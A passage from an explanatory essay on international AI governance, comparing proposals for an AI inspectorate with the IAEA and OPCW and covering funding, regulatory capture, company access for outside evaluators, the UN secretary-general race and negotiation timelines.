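The third aim would amount to inspection if governments made it compulsory, but Burnham has not said who would choose the experts or what would happen if they found a problem. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Britain is also asking other countries to accept common safeguards before it has its own dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes this sequence as deliberate.

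The G20 may be a difficult place to agree on a compact. In September 2026 its technology ministers, meeting in North Carolina under the American presidency, called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) allows for "engagement in international discussions", but committing to discussions is much weaker than committing to admit inspectors. The Greek outlet Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable as further obstacles.

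#### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. This could win it many members, but an organisation led by China and based in Shanghai would struggle to reassure the United States, the other main competitor in AI. China has also courted the UN. UN Secretary-General Guterres and President Xi Jinping both appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

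#### Washington's informal controls

The United States' formal measures were voluntary. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. In September President Donald Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code on AI safety. AFP concludes that American regulators are unlikely to intervene.

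On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, describes the result as licensing in practice. The US government can evidently stop a leading company within days and without a new law. An international agreement could use that ability, but other countries have no say in how the US government uses it and no way to check that it applies the same standard when doing so would go against American interests.

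#### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. On 20 November, the minor outlet News Made Clear reported in *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) that Trump said both leaders wanted to cooperate on safety rules.

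A channel like this lets one government ask the other about an alarming event without either having to admit foreigners to its data centres. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, 24 years before they agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. The AI channel suggests that both governments recognise a shared danger from accidents, but it is weak evidence that either would accept inspectors, because each still treats its own AI as a source of strength against the other.

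### Who will lead the UN next

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not chosen a successor. As with a resolution, a candidate needs nine votes and no veto, and the General Assembly then appoints the new secretary-general. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the results of the tenth informal ballot, held on 30 November.

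| Candidate | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, fears that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless governance keeps up, according to Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*. Grossi, the IAEA's head, had already voiced doubts in public about governing AI as a whole, and has called the technology "in and by itself neutral". Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat, is the candidate closest to the nuclear model. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that she wants states to regulate AI like nuclear weapons and the United States and China to reach a deal. She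 was not among the leaders in the ballot.

The choice of the next UN Secretary-General will mostly affect how much attention AI gets. Guterres has used the office to organise summits and set deadlines, and a successor who cared less could let the one-year deadline pass without comment. But no Secretary-General can create an inspectorate, and the five permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto a candidate, could also veto sanctions against a state that broke an AI treaty.

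### Companies as the party under inspection

Governments or their contractors ran most of the nuclear plants that worried negotiators in 1946. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and treaties do not normally bind companies. An AI inspectorate would have to work like the OPCW, which relies on each government to pass laws requiring its own chemical companies to admit inspectors.

Industry sometimes supports oversight. American chemical manufacturers helped to shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. They had a commercial reason. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and the industry estimated that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join. AI companies might support inspection for a similar reason if major markets or chip suppliers shut out those that refused.

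#### Access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside safety evaluators work inside the company. They would have desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings, including what access they "received or didn't receive", without Anthropic's editorial control. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, expressed support within hours.

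Ough notes that some earlier safety promises did not last. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Ough also suggests that Amodei's plan may survive because it could keep legislators away, which gives companies a reason to keep the promise and outsiders a reason to be wary of it. A company can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become embarrassing, whereas a state that expels IAEA inspectors breaks a legal obligation and at least alerts other governments that something is wrong. Voluntary access still helps show what evaluators need to see, and a later law could make the same access compulsory.

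#### Money

Whoever funds an inspectorate can influence it. The OPCW was short of a quarter of its budget in 2026 because it depends on governments for money. Relying on donations from companies would be worse, because the inspectorate would be inspecting its own donors. Compulsory fees are safer than donations. The American nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and they cannot cut their payments when they dislike a decision. An AI body could charge companies in proportion to computing power, with governments collecting the money.

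Lack of money is a poor explanation for the absence of an international inspectorate, because national governments have already found large sums for work on AI. Britain's 2026 budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, into AI-powered cyber defences, and into protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Only part of this is for testing, but the total is more than the IAEA's regular budget for a year.

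#### Expertise and capture

Inspectors usually learn their trade from the people they inspect. The IAEA has sent its inspectors to train at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, since 1980, because few other places have the necessary plutonium. AI companies have most of the experience of training the largest models and can pay far more than a public body. An AI inspectorate would probably have to borrow staff from these companies, and some of its inspectors would expect to work for them later.

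This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. It can happen without bribery. American aviation regulation is a popular model for AI, but the regulator relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators blamed conflicts of interest in this arrangement, among other failures. An AI inspectorate that relied on companies' tests of their own models would face the same risk.

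Giving one body the job of both promoting and policing a technology makes regulatory capture more likely. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up because the two roles conflicted. The IAEA still does both, and so would several of the bodies proposed for AI. Promotion helped the IAEA attract members, but an AI body could leave promotion to a separate fund.

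National regulators already use other protections, such as a waiting period before an inspector may join a company and a rule against inspecting a former employer. International staff also owe less to any one country's leading company than a national regulator does, although that country's government may still defend the company. If the company were important to the country's military or economy, capture by the company would be difficult to distinguish from capture by the state.

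### One agency or several institutions

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares a single AI body with many separate ones. A central body can have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, and it prevents governments and companies from choosing whichever body has the weakest rules. But it may be slow, and its founders may have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body could help, but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many.

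International AI governance is already scattered across many bodies and agreements. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an ethics recommendation from UNESCO, a scientific panel, an annual dialogue and talks on autonomous weapons within the UN alone. The Paris Call, China's proposed organisation, the Manchester Compact and the channel between Washington and Beijing would add to these. A company could truthfully claim to follow one set of principles while ignoring stricter ones.

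Supporters of overlapping institutions can point to the nuclear system, which has never been a single agency. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed a suppliers' group to tighten their rules. They could do this without amending the NPT or waiting for all its members. A separate organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The treaty it serves dates from 1996 and has never come into force, but the network detected all six North Korean tests. Each institution covered a gap left by another, and a political failure in one did not shut down the rest.

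Overlap between institutions is more useful for some tasks than for others. Several bodies can study the same risk, and disagreement between them may expose a mistake. Countries can also share incident reports through more than one channel. Chip accounting is harder to split, because one country's exports have to match another's imports. If the United States and its allies kept one registry and China kept another, a smuggled chip could be missing from both, and neither side would trust the other's total. It would be sensible to keep one shared set of accounts for hardware and have several institutions for science, standards and assistance.

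Governments could start the other institutions without waiting for the two leading states to agree on the accounts. But they might then cite the number of summits they hold as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Including them makes the process fairer, but it does not help inspectors get access to the largest data centres.

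### How long the earlier bodies took

The IAEA opened about three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it, but did not agree on its full inspection system until the early 1970s. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, but the OPCW did not begin work until 1997.

The UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks AI can complete. The table uses this rate to show how much that length would grow in the time it took to set up some earlier arrangements, and in the year that Guterres has asked for.

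| Arrangement | Period | Months | Growth if doubling every 7 months | Growth if doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, from proposal to opening | December 1953 to July 1957 | 44 | about 80 times | about 2,000 times |
| Montreal Protocol, from first talks to entry into force | December 1986 to January 1989 | 25 | 12 times | about 75 times |
| UN panel on AI, from commitment to first report | September 2024 to July 2026 | 21 | 8 times | about 40 times |
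| Guterres's proposed framework | November 2026 to November 2027 | 12 | 3 times | 8 times |

These figures measure one kind of ability, and the trend may not last. They do not mean AI would become 80 times as dangerous in 44 months. But if negotiators took as long as the IAEA's founders, AI systems would be very different by the time they finished a treaty. Even the ozone treaty, one of the fastest successes in environmental diplomacy, took just over two years.

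Existing bodies can act much faster than new ones. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm, and IAEA inspectors began work there about six weeks later. In September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council approved a plan for Syria's chemical weapons, and inspectors reached Damascus four days later. Both organisations already had trained staff and equipment, and in both cases the great powers agreed and Iraq and Syria had little choice.

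Governments can also start an institution before its treaty is complete. The states that met in Chicago in 1944 to plan the future of civil aviation created a provisional organisation, which began work in June 1945, almost two years before the permanent one. An AI equivalent could hire inspectors and run trial visits at data centres in willing countries while negotiations continued. It would have no power over anyone who refused, but inspections under a later treaty could begin without years of hiring and training.

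Such a body could count chips, monitor the entrances to data centres and check whether companies had reported incidents, but it could not yet certify that an advanced model was safe. The British institute's directors wrote, in the letter Faisal quotes, that they had no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Governments could remove most of the other causes of delay by agreeing to do so, but certification would have to wait for further research.
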